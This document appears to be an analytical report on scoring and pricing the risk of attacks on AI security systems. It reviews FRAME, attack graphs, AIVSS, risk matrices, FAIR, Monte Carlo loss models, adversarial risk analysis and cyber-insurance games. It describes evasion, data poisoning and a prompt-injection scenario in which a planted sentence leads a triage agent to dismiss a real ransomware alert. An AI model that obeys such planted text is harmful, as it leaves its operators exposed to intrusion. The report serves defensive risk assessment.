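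The experts saw FRAME's rankings before judging them and settled their ratings in group discussion, which makes the ratings weaker evidence that the rankings are accurate. Approving a plausible list is easier than arriving at the same list independently. The study also did not compare the rankings with real attacks or losses. The experts suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may detect an attack that needs thousands.

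A language model extracted the success rates from papers, and a manual check of 50 random records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Any error in a success rate passes directly into the final score. The published attacks are also a biased sample. Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, and FRAME's dataset includes only papers from prominent conferences and journals. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. Many of the attacks target bare models, which are easier to fool than complete products. All this probably makes the success rates too high for a typical deployer, although old papers may understate what newer attack tools can do. FRAME also cannot rank prompt injection, one of the main threats to a triage agent, because its list of attacks has no entry for it.

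FRAME also overstates how much defences reduce risk. To rescore an attack after a developer has retrained the model to resist it, FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models. For the review-ranking model, a 30% success rate reduced the score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes a success rate, which the new rate should replace. As a result, a defence that left an attack's success rate unchanged at 50% would appear to halve the risk.

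### A model attack as one step in an intrusion

FRAME scores each model separately, but intruders often combine an attack on a model with ordinary hacking. An attack graph maps the routes by which an intruder could reach a goal. MulVAL, an open-source tool, builds such graphs from facts about a network and rules about attacks. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program on it has a certain flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but when several rules lead to the same result, any one of them is enough.

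*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extended MulVAL to machine learning. The original tool treated a training data file like any other file, even though someone who alters it can change the decisions of a model on another machine. The extension adds facts such as where the training data is stored, who can write to it, and whether the model retrains automatically.

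The researchers demonstrated the tool on an invented company whose model retrains every hour. The attacker aimed to make the model misjudge an input, either by evasion or by poisoning the training data. The tool multiplies the likelihoods of all the steps on a path, then multiplies the result by the impact.

| | Evasion path | Poisoning path |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the web server | Not needed | 0.71 |
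| Breaking into the training database | Not needed | 0.61 |
| Attacking the model | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood of the whole path | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion but half the risk, because the intruder must first break into two other systems. The company could block that path by repairing the web server, without changing the model. It can't block evasion this way, because the attacker only has to submit inputs, as anyone can to a mail filter.

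The graph in this demonstration ends when the model makes a mistake. For a security product, it should continue past that point. In the hypothetical factory case from the first section, the triage agent's mistake comes after the intruder plants the text and before the ransomware. A graph of the whole intrusion could show that separating the factory's network from the office network lowers the risk, even if the agent is as easy to fool as before.

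Bitton and colleagues based the likelihoods in the table on weights from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), not on measured frequencies. CVSS is the standard way to rate software flaws, and it uses the values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 to weight how complex an attack is. Bitton and colleagues applied the same values to attacks on models, according to how well each attack performs. The printed equation gives the best-performing attacks the lowest likelihood, but the worked example gives them the highest, which makes more sense. Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent. An intruder skilled enough to take over the web server is probably more likely than average to manage the next step too, so the calculation may understate the risk from capable attackers.

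The researchers also scored the severity of attacks on models by asking eight experts to compare attack characteristics in pairs. The experts agreed fairly well, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated some evasion and model-theft attacks as the most severe because these require little access, and poisoning as less severe because the attacker must be able to change the training data. The experts' agreement makes the score consistent, but it does not show that the highest-rated attacks cause the greatest losses.

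### Scores for AI vulnerabilities

CVSS rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, based on how easy they are to exploit and what damage they do. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own risk score for AI, argues that CVSS has no way to include risks specific to AI. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested CVSS and three other established systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. The ratings varied little between attacks, especially in systems such as CVSS that offer a few fixed answers to each question, so they are of little help in deciding which attacks to deal with first.

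The scoring method may partly explain the low variation. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed their reasoning and averaged their answers, which tends to remove differences. As a check, the researchers had the models rate nine known software flaws. The models' CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven flaws, but their ratings under SSVC, which sorts flaws by the response they require, matched for only one. Some of the attacks may really be about equally severe, so the low variation is not necessarily an error.

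OWASP published a scoring system designed for AI agents, AIVSS version 0.8, in 2026. It starts from a flaw's CVSS score *B* and adds an amount for the agent's powers. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including its autonomy, its tools and its memory. If the factors add up to *K*, the score is

[*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*K*/10) × *T*] × *M*.

*T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* accounts for protective measures and ranges from 1 down to 0.67, so protection can cut a score by at most a third.

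A demonstrated prompt-injection flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and no protective measures gets a final score of 7.2 in a triage agent that can only recommend actions and whose factors add up to 3. The same flaw gets 8.3 in an agent that can disconnect servers and whose factors add up to 6. Both scores are "high" on the usual CVSS scale, and OWASP advises users to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, even though the second agent could stop a production line. An assessor might also raise the second agent's CVSS score, because the latest version of CVSS counts damage to connected systems, but that would count the agent's permissions twice. In an agent that scores 1 on all ten factors, every unprotected flaw that attackers already exploit scores 10, even if it would be minor elsewhere.

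OWASP supports AIVSS with worked examples and a survey of its contributors. Neither tests whether flaws with higher scores lead to more attacks or costlier ones.

### Why a score cannot set a premium

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so the step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same difference in financial loss as the step from 9 to 10. It also tells users not to average the scores. The same caution applies to the inputs, because the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ratings that are only rankings.

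An insurer needs more than a ranking of risks to set premiums. If scores of 4 and 8 show only which risk is worse, their squares, 16 and 64, would work equally well because they keep the same order. But an insurer that charged in proportion to the scores would charge the riskier deployer twice as much using the original scores and four times as much using the squares, and the scoring system gives no basis for choosing between them.

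The scores also leave out most of what determines losses. FRAME estimates whether an attack would work, but not how many times a year anyone will try it. Its "very high" harm might mean a loss of 50,000 dollars for a small firm and 50 million for a bank. Because FRAME multiplies likelihood by impact, its score, like an average loss, can be the same for a likely attack that does moderate harm and an unlikely one that would be ruinous.

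Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks end up in the same cell. A matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks higher.

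Suppose a risk matrix separates low from high frequency at a 50% chance per year, and low from high severity at 5 million dollars. A risk with a 40% chance per year of costing 3.5 million dollars is low on both, so its priority is low. A risk with a 10% chance of costing 6.5 million is low in frequency and high in severity, so its priority is medium. Yet the first has an expected annual loss of 1.4 million dollars, and the second only 650,000. An insurer that set premiums by the matrix would charge less for the risk that costs more on average.

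Errors like this are most common when frequent events tend to cause small losses and rare events large ones. A post on the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a matrix can then rank risks less accurately than random ordering would. Security losses often follow this pattern, with many minor frauds and a few disastrous intrusions.

Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, objects that Cox's paper used poor definitions of consequences and few definitions of likelihood. Better definitions would make assessors more consistent, but they would not fix the example above, where the ranking is wrong even though the boundaries are exact. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes work on an alternative that still maps attack paths but replaces the ratings with quantities. Such a tool needs estimates of how often attackers will try and how much each successful attack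 will cost, and neither FRAME nor AIVSS provides them.

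## From attack probabilities to a loss in money

A frequency-severity model replaces the score with estimates of how many losses a deployer will suffer in a year and how much each will cost. Attack success rates inform the first estimate. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to find because few losses from attacks on AI security systems are on record and attackers can change their behavior within weeks.

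### An invented firm

Suppose attackers make 40 serious attempts a year on a firm's AI email filter. Of these, 5% evade the filter, and 10% of those that evade it cause a loss, for instance because an employee pays a false invoice. The frequency is

40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.2 losses a year,

or one loss every five years on average. Nine losses in ten cost 200,000 dollars, and the tenth costs 3.2 million. The mean severity is therefore 0.9 × 200,000 + 0.1 × 3,200,000 = 500,000 dollars, and the expected annual loss is 0.2 × 500,000 = 100,000 dollars.

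No actual year costs 100,000 dollars. To see what the years look like, an analyst needs the probability of each possible number of losses. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate *λ*. The probability of exactly *n* losses is

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*n* / *n*!.

With *λ* = 0.2, about 82% of years have no loss, 16% have one and 2% have more. Combining these probabilities with the two possible costs gives the chance that a year's total loss reaches a given amount. A graph of these chances is called a loss exceedance curve.

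| Total loss in a year | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 18.1% |
| $400,000 | 3.4% |
| $3.2 million | 2.0% |
| $3.4 million | 0.3% |

The 95th percentile, the smallest amount that covers at least 95% of years, is 200,000 dollars. The 99th percentile is 3.2 million.

The firm can use the expected annual loss to judge what a defence is worth. A better filter that halved the evasion rate would save 50,000 dollars a year on average. An insurer also starts from the expected loss when it sets a premium. The firm can use the 95th percentile to decide how much cash to keep for a bad year, and so how large a retention it could bear. The 99th percentile helps the firm decide how much insurance to buy, since a loss of 3.2 million dollars might bankrupt it.

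A percentile does not show how large the losses beyond it are. In the worst 5% of years, this firm loses about 1.5 million dollars on average, more than seven times its 95th percentile. This kind of average is called conditional value at risk, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure the tail of losses caused by AI agents.

### Simulating many years

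With only two possible costs, the table can be worked out by hand. Realistic models have many kinds of attack and a continuous range of costs, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of imaginary years. For each year, it

1. draws a number of losses from the frequency distribution;
2. draws a cost for each loss from the severity distribution;
3. adds up the costs and records the total.

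After 10,000 simulated years, the average of the yearly totals estimates the expected annual loss, and the 9,500th total in ascending order estimates the 95th percentile. For the invented firm, the average would fall within about 9,000 dollars of the true expected loss of 100,000 dollars in 19 runs out of 20. Simulating a million years would narrow that margin to about 900 dollars. These margins cover only the simulation's random error, so simulating more years would not correct the error from a wrong evasion rate.

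*MAGIC* (2022), a paper on assessing cyber incidents, describes a simpler version in which experts give each threat a single yearly probability and a 90% interval for its cost. This version counts at most one loss per threat each year. For the invented firm, it would lower the estimate of the expected annual loss to about 91,000 dollars. The error would be much larger for a bank that suffers the same kind of fraud every week.

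### The FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, breaks frequency and severity into smaller parts that are easier to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a leading method for expressing cyber risk in money, usually with Monte Carlo simulation, and notes that cyber insurers have pushed for such figures. The basic equation, in the current terms of the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), is

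loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility.

The invented firm has a threat event frequency of 40 attempts a year. Its susceptibility, the probability that an attempt becomes a loss, is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. An analyst can split the threat event frequency into how often attackers come across the firm and how likely they are to act when they do. That likelihood depends on the value, effort and risk the attackers expect.

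FAIR divides severity into primary loss, which follows directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of others, such as customers and regulators. The invented firm might lose 200,000 dollars directly in every event and, in one event out of ten, a further 3 million when customers sue. The mean loss per event is again 500,000 dollars. FAIR also gives analysts a checklist of six forms of loss: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage.

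The FAIR standard prescribes no data source or probability distribution, so two analysts can both follow it and reach very different figures. Some FAIR results also don't describe a full range of losses. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* gives a sample result of a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of 5 million dollars. That implies an expected loss of 250,000 dollars, but a deployer choosing an insurance limit would also need to know how much more the leak could cost. Lebo works for Safe Security, which sells software for such calculations and advises the FAIR Institute.

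One of FAIR's ways of estimating susceptibility suits AI security systems poorly. The analyst ranks the attacker's capability as a percentile of all attackers and compares it with the strength of the defence. A defence rated between 70% and 90% should repel everyone below that range and fail against everyone above it. This assumes that a single scale can rank both attackers and defences. In Anthropic's tests, the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 depended on the kind of attacker, so neither model has a single strength to place on that scale. FAIR also allows analysts to enter susceptibility directly, which is safer when a relevant attack success rate is available.

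The success rate and the number of attempts must then use the same unit. Suppose the 5% evasion rate applied to a single email, and each of the 40 attempts consisted of 20 different emails. If the emails succeeded independently, 64% of attempts would get at least one through. The firm would then expect 2.6 losses a year instead of 0.2, totaling about 1.3 million dollars.

Published attack totals seldom make clear what counts as one attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Divided among 3,000 criminals, their rough estimate, that would be about 160,000 attempts per person per year. Their own model uses 200 attempts a year for a group of ten. The published figure probably includes automated activity that they would not count as an attempt.

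### An estimate for attacks on machine learning

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn the likelihoods of attacks on machine-learning systems, and ranges for their impact, into a distribution of losses. For a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, it estimates an expected loss of about 1.6 million dollars a year. The distribution has a heavy tail, so extremely costly outcomes are rare but not negligible.

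The paper's abstract does not identify which inputs were data and which were judgement. The likelihoods are probably based largely on judgement, because field reports do not count attempts against machine-learning models. The impact range could be based on records of ordinary ransomware, which are far more plentiful. A deployer would need to know the source of each input, and the size of the organisation in the scenario, before applying the estimate to its own business.

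Malik and colleagues also ran the framework on evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. This indicates that it can handle different kinds of attack, but testing its accuracy would require comparing its estimates with actual losses.

### Claims, incident records and judgement

Insurers prefer to estimate losses from past claims. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) explains why cyber claims are a weak basis for this, even for ordinary attacks. The claims history is short, and threats and defences change quickly. Companies also do not claim for losses smaller than their retention, and they have reasons not to disclose others. For AI agents, according to Xu and colleagues, there are no histories of closed claims at all.

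Databases of public incidents contain more cases, but a few enormous losses can dominate their averages. Böhme and colleagues cite a study of 994 cyber incidents between 1971 and 2009 with a mean loss of 40.5 million dollars and a median of 1.9 million. The largest loss was 13.3 billion dollars, which accounts for about a third of the mean. An analysis of 176 insurance claims in 2016 found an average cost of about 0.7 million dollars. The two averages are not comparable because large losses are more likely to become public, while claims cover only insured companies and often only part of their costs. Both sets of figures are also old, so they are more useful for showing how cyber losses are distributed than for estimating their present size.

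An analyst can combine industry figures with a firm's own experience. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fits a log-normal curve to the published median and 95th percentile of losses in a sector, then adjusts the curve as the firm records its own losses. In a log-normal curve, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, so most losses are moderate and a few are very large.

The expected loss depends heavily on the choice of curve. A single loss at the invented firm has a median of 200,000 dollars and a 95th percentile of 3.2 million. A log-normal curve that matches both figures has a mean of about 828,000 dollars instead of 500,000. This raises the expected annual loss from 100,000 to 166,000 dollars, although nothing about the firm or its attackers has changed. Under the log-normal curve, one loss in a hundred exceeds 10 million dollars. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* acknowledges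 that even this curve understates the most extreme losses.

For the frequency, Bayesian methods can combine expert judgement with observation. Suppose the firm gives its experts' estimate of 0.2 losses a year the same weight as five years of records containing one loss. After *t* more years with *n* losses, the estimate becomes

(1 + *n*) / (5 + *t*).

Three years without a loss would reduce the estimated probability to 0.125 and the expected annual loss to 62,500 dollars. These reductions are justified only if the loss-free years are evidence of lower risk, which they may not be.

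For AI agents, researchers have tried to replace the missing claims data with simulation and rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes simulating deployments to find out how a system fails, then multiplying severity by probability and by usage. Usage suits accidental errors, because an agent that handles twice as many tasks has twice as many chances to make one. It is less suitable for attacks, because a triage agent that reads twice as many logs does not necessarily attract twice as many intruders.

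Xu and colleagues estimate losses from an agent's record of actions. They use rules to score each action on factors such as how hard it is to reverse and how many systems it could affect, then factor in the value of the customer's assets. Reviewers accepted 295 of the 300 resulting loss labels unchanged, so the rules seem reasonable to experts, but there are no insurance claims to check them against. In a test on 5,000 coding runs, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

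The rules would miss one of the main risks of a triage agent, which is that it fails to report a real attack. They multiply the rest of the score by how irreversible an action is, so an action that only reads data counts as harmless. If a planted sentence leads the agent to dismiss a real ransomware alert, the agent has done nothing irreversible, but the ransomware could stop a factory. The loss estimate for a security agent therefore has to include the attacks it misses as well as the actions it takes.

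### How wide the estimate becomes

Murray and colleagues built nine models of how AI could help cybercriminals. The models don't cover attacks on AI security systems, but the calculations have the same structure. In a model of ransomware against small companies, nine security experts estimated each input by giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers and then revised them. In each run, the simulation picked one expert at random and drew every input from that expert's ranges. The final distribution therefore includes the experts' disagreements, which averaging their best guesses would have hidden.

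The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate five security experts. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones and varied less between simulated experts. A deployer that used a model instead of human experts to save money might get an estimate that was too low and misleadingly precise.

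Even the figures for a world without AI were very uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimated that about ten criminal groups carry out this type of ransomware attack, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They started from 700 criminals or groups who rent ransomware and multiplied by a series of rough shares, such as the 40% assumed to target companies of the right size. They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the low values give 75 and the high values give 20,000. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, and the simulation takes this into account. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions.

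The invented firm's estimate widens in the same way. Suppose the firm is 90% confident that each of its three frequency inputs lies between a third of its best guess and three times that guess. Its 90% range is then 13 to 120 for the number of attempts and 1.7% to 15% for the evasion rate. If the three errors are independent and log-normally distributed, the 90% range for the frequency is 0.03 to 1.3 losses a year. With severity unchanged, the corresponding range for the expected annual loss is 15,000 to 670,000 dollars.

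The average over all these possibilities is about 195,000 dollars, almost twice the figure from the best guesses, because guessing an input three times too low changes the loss by more dollars than guessing it three times too high. A firm that only multiplies its best guesses will therefore underestimate its expected loss. The range would be wider still if the errors were correlated, as they might be if skilled attackers both try more often and evade the filter more easily. The next section considers attackers who respond to the defence.

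### When last year's frequency is out of date

The number of attempts can change faster than the records used to estimate it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts still had not seen one. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). A deployer that relied on the first two reports to update its estimate in early November would have missed a rise that had already begun.

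The attackers used automated tools with cheap AI models to find and exploit known weaknesses in systems connected to the internet. An analyst at CrowdStrike, which sells security products, described an AI agent that found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina in 90 minutes. Although these were not attacks on AI security systems, and the article gives no figure for the increase, they show how quickly the number of attempts can grow once each one costs less.

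Suppose attempts on the invented firm's filter tripled to 120 a year and nothing else changed. The expected annual loss would triple to 300,000 dollars, but the 95th percentile would rise sixteenfold, from 200,000 dollars to 3.2 million, because the chance of at least one large loss in a year would rise from 2.0% to 5.8%, just above the 5% of years that the 95th percentile excludes. Cash reserves based on the old percentile would be far too small.

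Two months after the increase, the three-year average in the firm's own records would have risen only from 40 attempts a year to 44. Losses would reveal the increase even more slowly, because the firm would still have a 90% chance of suffering none in those two months. The number of recent attempts would reveal it much sooner, with about 20 in two months instead of the usual 7. However, the firm can count only the attempts it notices, and the ones that evade the filter are the hardest to notice.

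Losses may not rise in proportion to the number of attempts. Officials at the cyber security centre said that attacks of this kind generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. With many more attempts, the success rate might fall below the 5% measured against earlier attackers, or rise above it if the new tools are better at evasion. The firm would have to test its filter against the new attacks to find out.

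## Modelling an attacker who responds to the defence

Attackers decide whether to attack, and a firm that changes its defence may change that decision. The loss estimate for the invented firm leaves this out because it assumes a fixed 40 attempts a year. Analysts can instead use game theory, or a related method called adversarial risk analysis, to estimate the number of attempts from the attacker's costs and gains.

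### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack costs the attacker 10,000 dollars. The defender does not know how much the attacker would gain from a successful attack, and considers every amount between 0 and 400,000 dollars equally likely. The attacker attacks if the probability of success times the gain exceeds the cost.

If attacks succeed 5% of the time, they are profitable on average only when the prize exceeds 200,000 dollars, so the chance of an attack is 50%. If a new evasion method raises the success rate to 10%, the threshold falls to 100,000 dollars and the chance of an attack rises to 75%. The expected number of successful attacks triples, from 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 to 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075, although the success rate only doubles. At a success rate of 2.5%, even the largest prize would only just cover the cost of an attack on average, and attacks stop.

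For a success rate *p*, a cost *C* and a largest prize *M*, the chance of an attack is 1 − *C*/(*pM*), as long as *pM* exceeds *C*. The expected number of successes is then

*p* × (1 − *C*/(*pM*)) = *p* − *C*/*M*.

*C*/*M* is 2.5% in the example. A model with a fixed number of attempts leaves out this subtraction, so it undervalues good defences. It would predict that cutting the success rate from 5% to 3% prevents 40% of successful attacks, but here the cut prevents 80%. If AI tools halved the attacker's cost, expected successes at a 5% success rate would rise by 50%, and the firm would have to cut the success rate to 1.25% to stop all attacks.

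If the victim loses what the attacker gains, a better defence also raises severity, because it discourages attackers from pursuing small prizes. The average successful attack costs 250,000 dollars at a 10% success rate and 300,000 dollars at 5%. A firm that looked only at its average loss per incident might wrongly conclude that its defence had got worse.

Attackers decide whether to attack based on the success rate they expect, which may differ from the true rate. If the true rate falls to 5% but the attacker still believes it is 10%, the chance of an attack stays at 75%. A hidden defence can therefore make attacks fail without deterring attackers from trying. Attackers who can buy a security product and practise on it probably have quite accurate beliefs about their success rate, so a vendor's exaggerated claims are unlikely to deter them.

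### Adversarial risk analysis

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the same reasoning to cases with many possible attacks and controls. The defender installs its controls, and the attacker observes them before choosing an attack. The defender predicts that choice by modelling the attacker's decision. It doesn't know the attacker's aims or beliefs, so it describes both with probability distributions.

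Let *e* be the defender's controls, *a* an attack and *x* its outcome. The defender draws at random a utility function *U*, which measures how much the attacker values each outcome, and a set of beliefs *P* about how likely each outcome is. The random optimal attack is

*A*(*e*) = argmaxₐ ∫ *U*(*a*, *x*) *P*(*x* | *a*, *e*) d*x*.

The integral is the attacker's expected utility from attack *a*, and argmax selects the attack for which it is highest. Since *U* and *P* are random, the best attack is random too. The defender's probability for each attack is

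*q*(*a* | *e*) = Pr(*A*(*e*) = *a*).

Monte Carlo simulation estimates this probability. The computer draws 1,000 possible attackers, finds the best attack for each, and counts how many would choose each attack. If 300 of them would launch a particular attack, its probability is 30%. Repeating this for every set of controls gives an attack probability that depends on the defence, which the frequency-severity model lacked. The threshold example is a simple case of the same method in which only the prize is unknown.

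The defender then chooses its controls *e* and an insurance policy *i* together. Let *c* be the year's total cost, including controls, premium and uninsured losses, and let *u* be the defender's own utility function. Leaving out accidents such as fires, the defender looks for the pair (*e*, *i*) with the highest value of

ψ(*e*, *i*) = Σₐ *q*(*a* | *e*) ∫ *u*(*c*) *p*(*c* | *a*, *e*, *i*) d*c*.

Choosing controls and insurance separately could waste money, because the premium depends on the controls, and controls that deter attacks leave less to insure. The utility function can also represent a firm that would pay more than its expected loss to avoid ruin.

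### A small firm and a hostile competitor

Rios Insua and colleagues tried the method on a Spanish document-management company with 60 employees and 90 computers, simplifying the case and disguising the data. In the model, fires and computer viruses strike at random, and the only deliberate attacker is a competitor that could overload the company's online service with traffic and win over its customers. The competitor chooses how many attacks to launch, up to 30. Each attack costs it 792 euros and has a 0.2% chance of being discovered, which would cost it 2.43 million euros on average.

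The company can choose from 40 sets of controls and four insurance options. One control is a service that absorbs hostile traffic. The table gives the share of attacks strong enough to overwhelm that service, calculated from the paper's assumptions, and the average number of attacks in the simulation.

| Traffic the service can absorb | Price | Attacks that get through | Average number of attacks |
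|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 2 gigabits per second | €2,400 | 95% | 27.8 |
| 5 gigabits per second | €3,600 | 44% | 26.6 |
| 10 gigabits per second | €4,800 | 3% | 21.3 |
| 1,000 gigabits per second | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

The recommended portfolio combines the largest traffic service with a firewall, an anti-fire system and comprehensive insurance. The controls cost 15,750 euros in total. The three best portfolios all include the largest traffic service.

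Up to 10 gigabits, the protection stops attacks from working but hardly deters the competitor. At that level, an attack earns the competitor about 1,200 euros on average, or 3% of the roughly 40,000 euros that a successful one is worth. It costs the competitor 792 euros, plus an expected 4,900 euros from the risk of discovery. A competitor that cared only about average profit would not attack, but the modelled competitor does so in every simulation, probably because Rios Insua and colleagues assume that it likes taking risks. The amount of deterrence in the model therefore depends on a guess about the attacker's attitude to risk. The recommendation is less sensitive to this guess. Even with the 10-gigabit service, the remaining attacks would cost the company about 25,000 euros a year, far more than the 7,200 euros it would pay to upgrade.

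The case is weaker evidence on insurance. In the model, the comprehensive policy pays 80% of the cost of fire damage and virus removal, but nothing for customers lost to the competitor. The company uses controls against its attacker and insurance mainly against accidents. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that the top portfolios have very similar scores and that many inputs are expert judgement, so modest changes to the inputs could reorder the portfolios.

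### Adding AI components

*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) divides a system into blocks, some of which are AI models, and simulates how an attack enters one block and spreads to others. The simulation needs the probability that each block's defence will fail. For an AI block, this can come from a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the strength of an attack. In one example, an image classifier under attack is right 87% of the time without a defence and 93% with one, so the failure probability falls from 13% to 7%.

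Camacho and colleagues also let attackers choose their victim. In their case study, a company that rents out automated cars has two rivals. A cyberterrorist group seeking notoriety and a criminal gang seeking data to sell each target whichever company offers them the highest expected utility. The owner can buy three controls: a module that protects the cars' AI from manipulated inputs for 300 euros, a firewall for 1,250, and a package of patching, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning for 1,750. The budget is 3,400 euros, and the law in this scenario requires at least a basic insurance policy that covers 65% of equipment damage.

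The best portfolio consists of the AI module, the patching package and the basic policy, for 2,300 euros.

| | Basic policy only | Best portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the yearly loss | €1,320,000 | €59,520 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | €1,498,000 | €72,756 |

The owner would still suffer some loss in about 83% of years. Buying all three controls with the basic policy would have cost 3,450 euros, 50 euros over the budget.

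A 95% reduction for 2,300 euros seems implausible, and the model's inputs explain much of it. Camacho and colleagues assume an average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year, a figure they derived from the number of US transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022. They therefore use a count for an entire sector as the frequency for one company. With no new controls, about 90% of these attacks get past the first line of defence in the model, and each of those costs an average of 21,000 euros. The total could be about 600,000 euros a year.

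The AI module also works implausibly well. It reduces the terrorists' chance of getting past the cars' perception system from 96% to 2.5%, a far larger improvement than the paper's example curve shows. The inputs came from public sources and two experts on the research team.

The model's structure applies to AI security systems better than its numbers do. Camacho and colleagues mention spam filters and malware detectors as controls that attackers can fool, and describe an attacker who poisons an intrusion detector while ransomware encrypts the backups. A model of the factory in the first section could treat the triage agent as one block and the production network as another, and use measured attack success rates as the agent's failure probability. For a language-model agent, a useful curve would plot the success rate against the number of attempts, since persistence matters more than the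 size of a change to the input. The effect of a defence should also be measured against adaptive attackers.

### When an insurer joins the game

Camacho and colleagues assume that buying insurance does not change how well a company protects itself. *Cyber Insurance* (Zhu, 2018) drops that assumption in a game with three players. The insurer sets the share of losses it will cover, the user chooses a level of protection, and the attacker chooses a level of attack. More cover makes the user protect less (moral hazard), but the attacker also attacks less, in the same proportion, so the expected loss stays the same. For example, if the insurer covers half the loss, the user and the attacker each make half the effort they would make without insurance.

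This reassuring result depends on Zhu's assumption that the attacker's gain equals the part of the loss that the user still bears, so insurance makes an attack less rewarding. That may describe a saboteur who wants to ruin the victim, but a thief keeps the stolen money whether or not an insurer reimburses the victim.

*FlipIn* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) uses a different game, in which the attacker's gain doesn't depend on the insurance. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a device. Either can seize it by paying for a move, and neither knows who is in control until making one. Criminals who find new ways past a malware detector are in a similar contest with the vendor that keeps retraining it.

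Let *G* be the attacker's gain from a full year in control and *g* the cost of each attacking move. Let *D* be the defender's loss from such a year and *d* the cost of each defensive move. The balance of power is

*r* = (*G*/*g*) / (*D*/*d*).

If *r* is at least 1 and the insurer covers a share *s* of the loss, the attacker controls the device for a share of the time equal to

1 − (1 − *s*)/(2*r*).

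At *r* = 1, the attacker is in control half the time without insurance and three-quarters of the time when insurance covers half the loss. With this cover, the defender moves a quarter as often as without insurance, and the attacker half as often. Suppose a full year under the attacker's control would cost the defender 1 million dollars. At the insurer's most profitable premium, the yearly amounts are as follows.

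| | No insurance | Half the loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Part of the loss the defender bears | $500,000 | $375,000 |
| Defender's spending on defence | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Premium | $0 | $500,000 |
| Defender's total cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The insurer collects 500,000 dollars, pays out 375,000 on average and keeps 125,000. This profit comes entirely from the defender's savings on defence. Losses rise by half, but losses and defence spending together fall from 1 million dollars to 875,000. The policy is profitable here only if protection weakens, because the model assumes the defender cares only about average cost. Real companies also buy insurance to avoid ruin, so an insurer can profit without any drop in protection.

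The insurer's profit is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), so the insurer does best by covering exactly half the loss. This result follows from the model's simple costs and doesn't show how much cover a real policy should provide. Zhang and Zhu find that no policy benefits both sides when *r* is below about 0.85. This happens when defence is cheap, the possible loss is large or the attacker has little to gain. In these cases, insurance would weaken a defence that works well.

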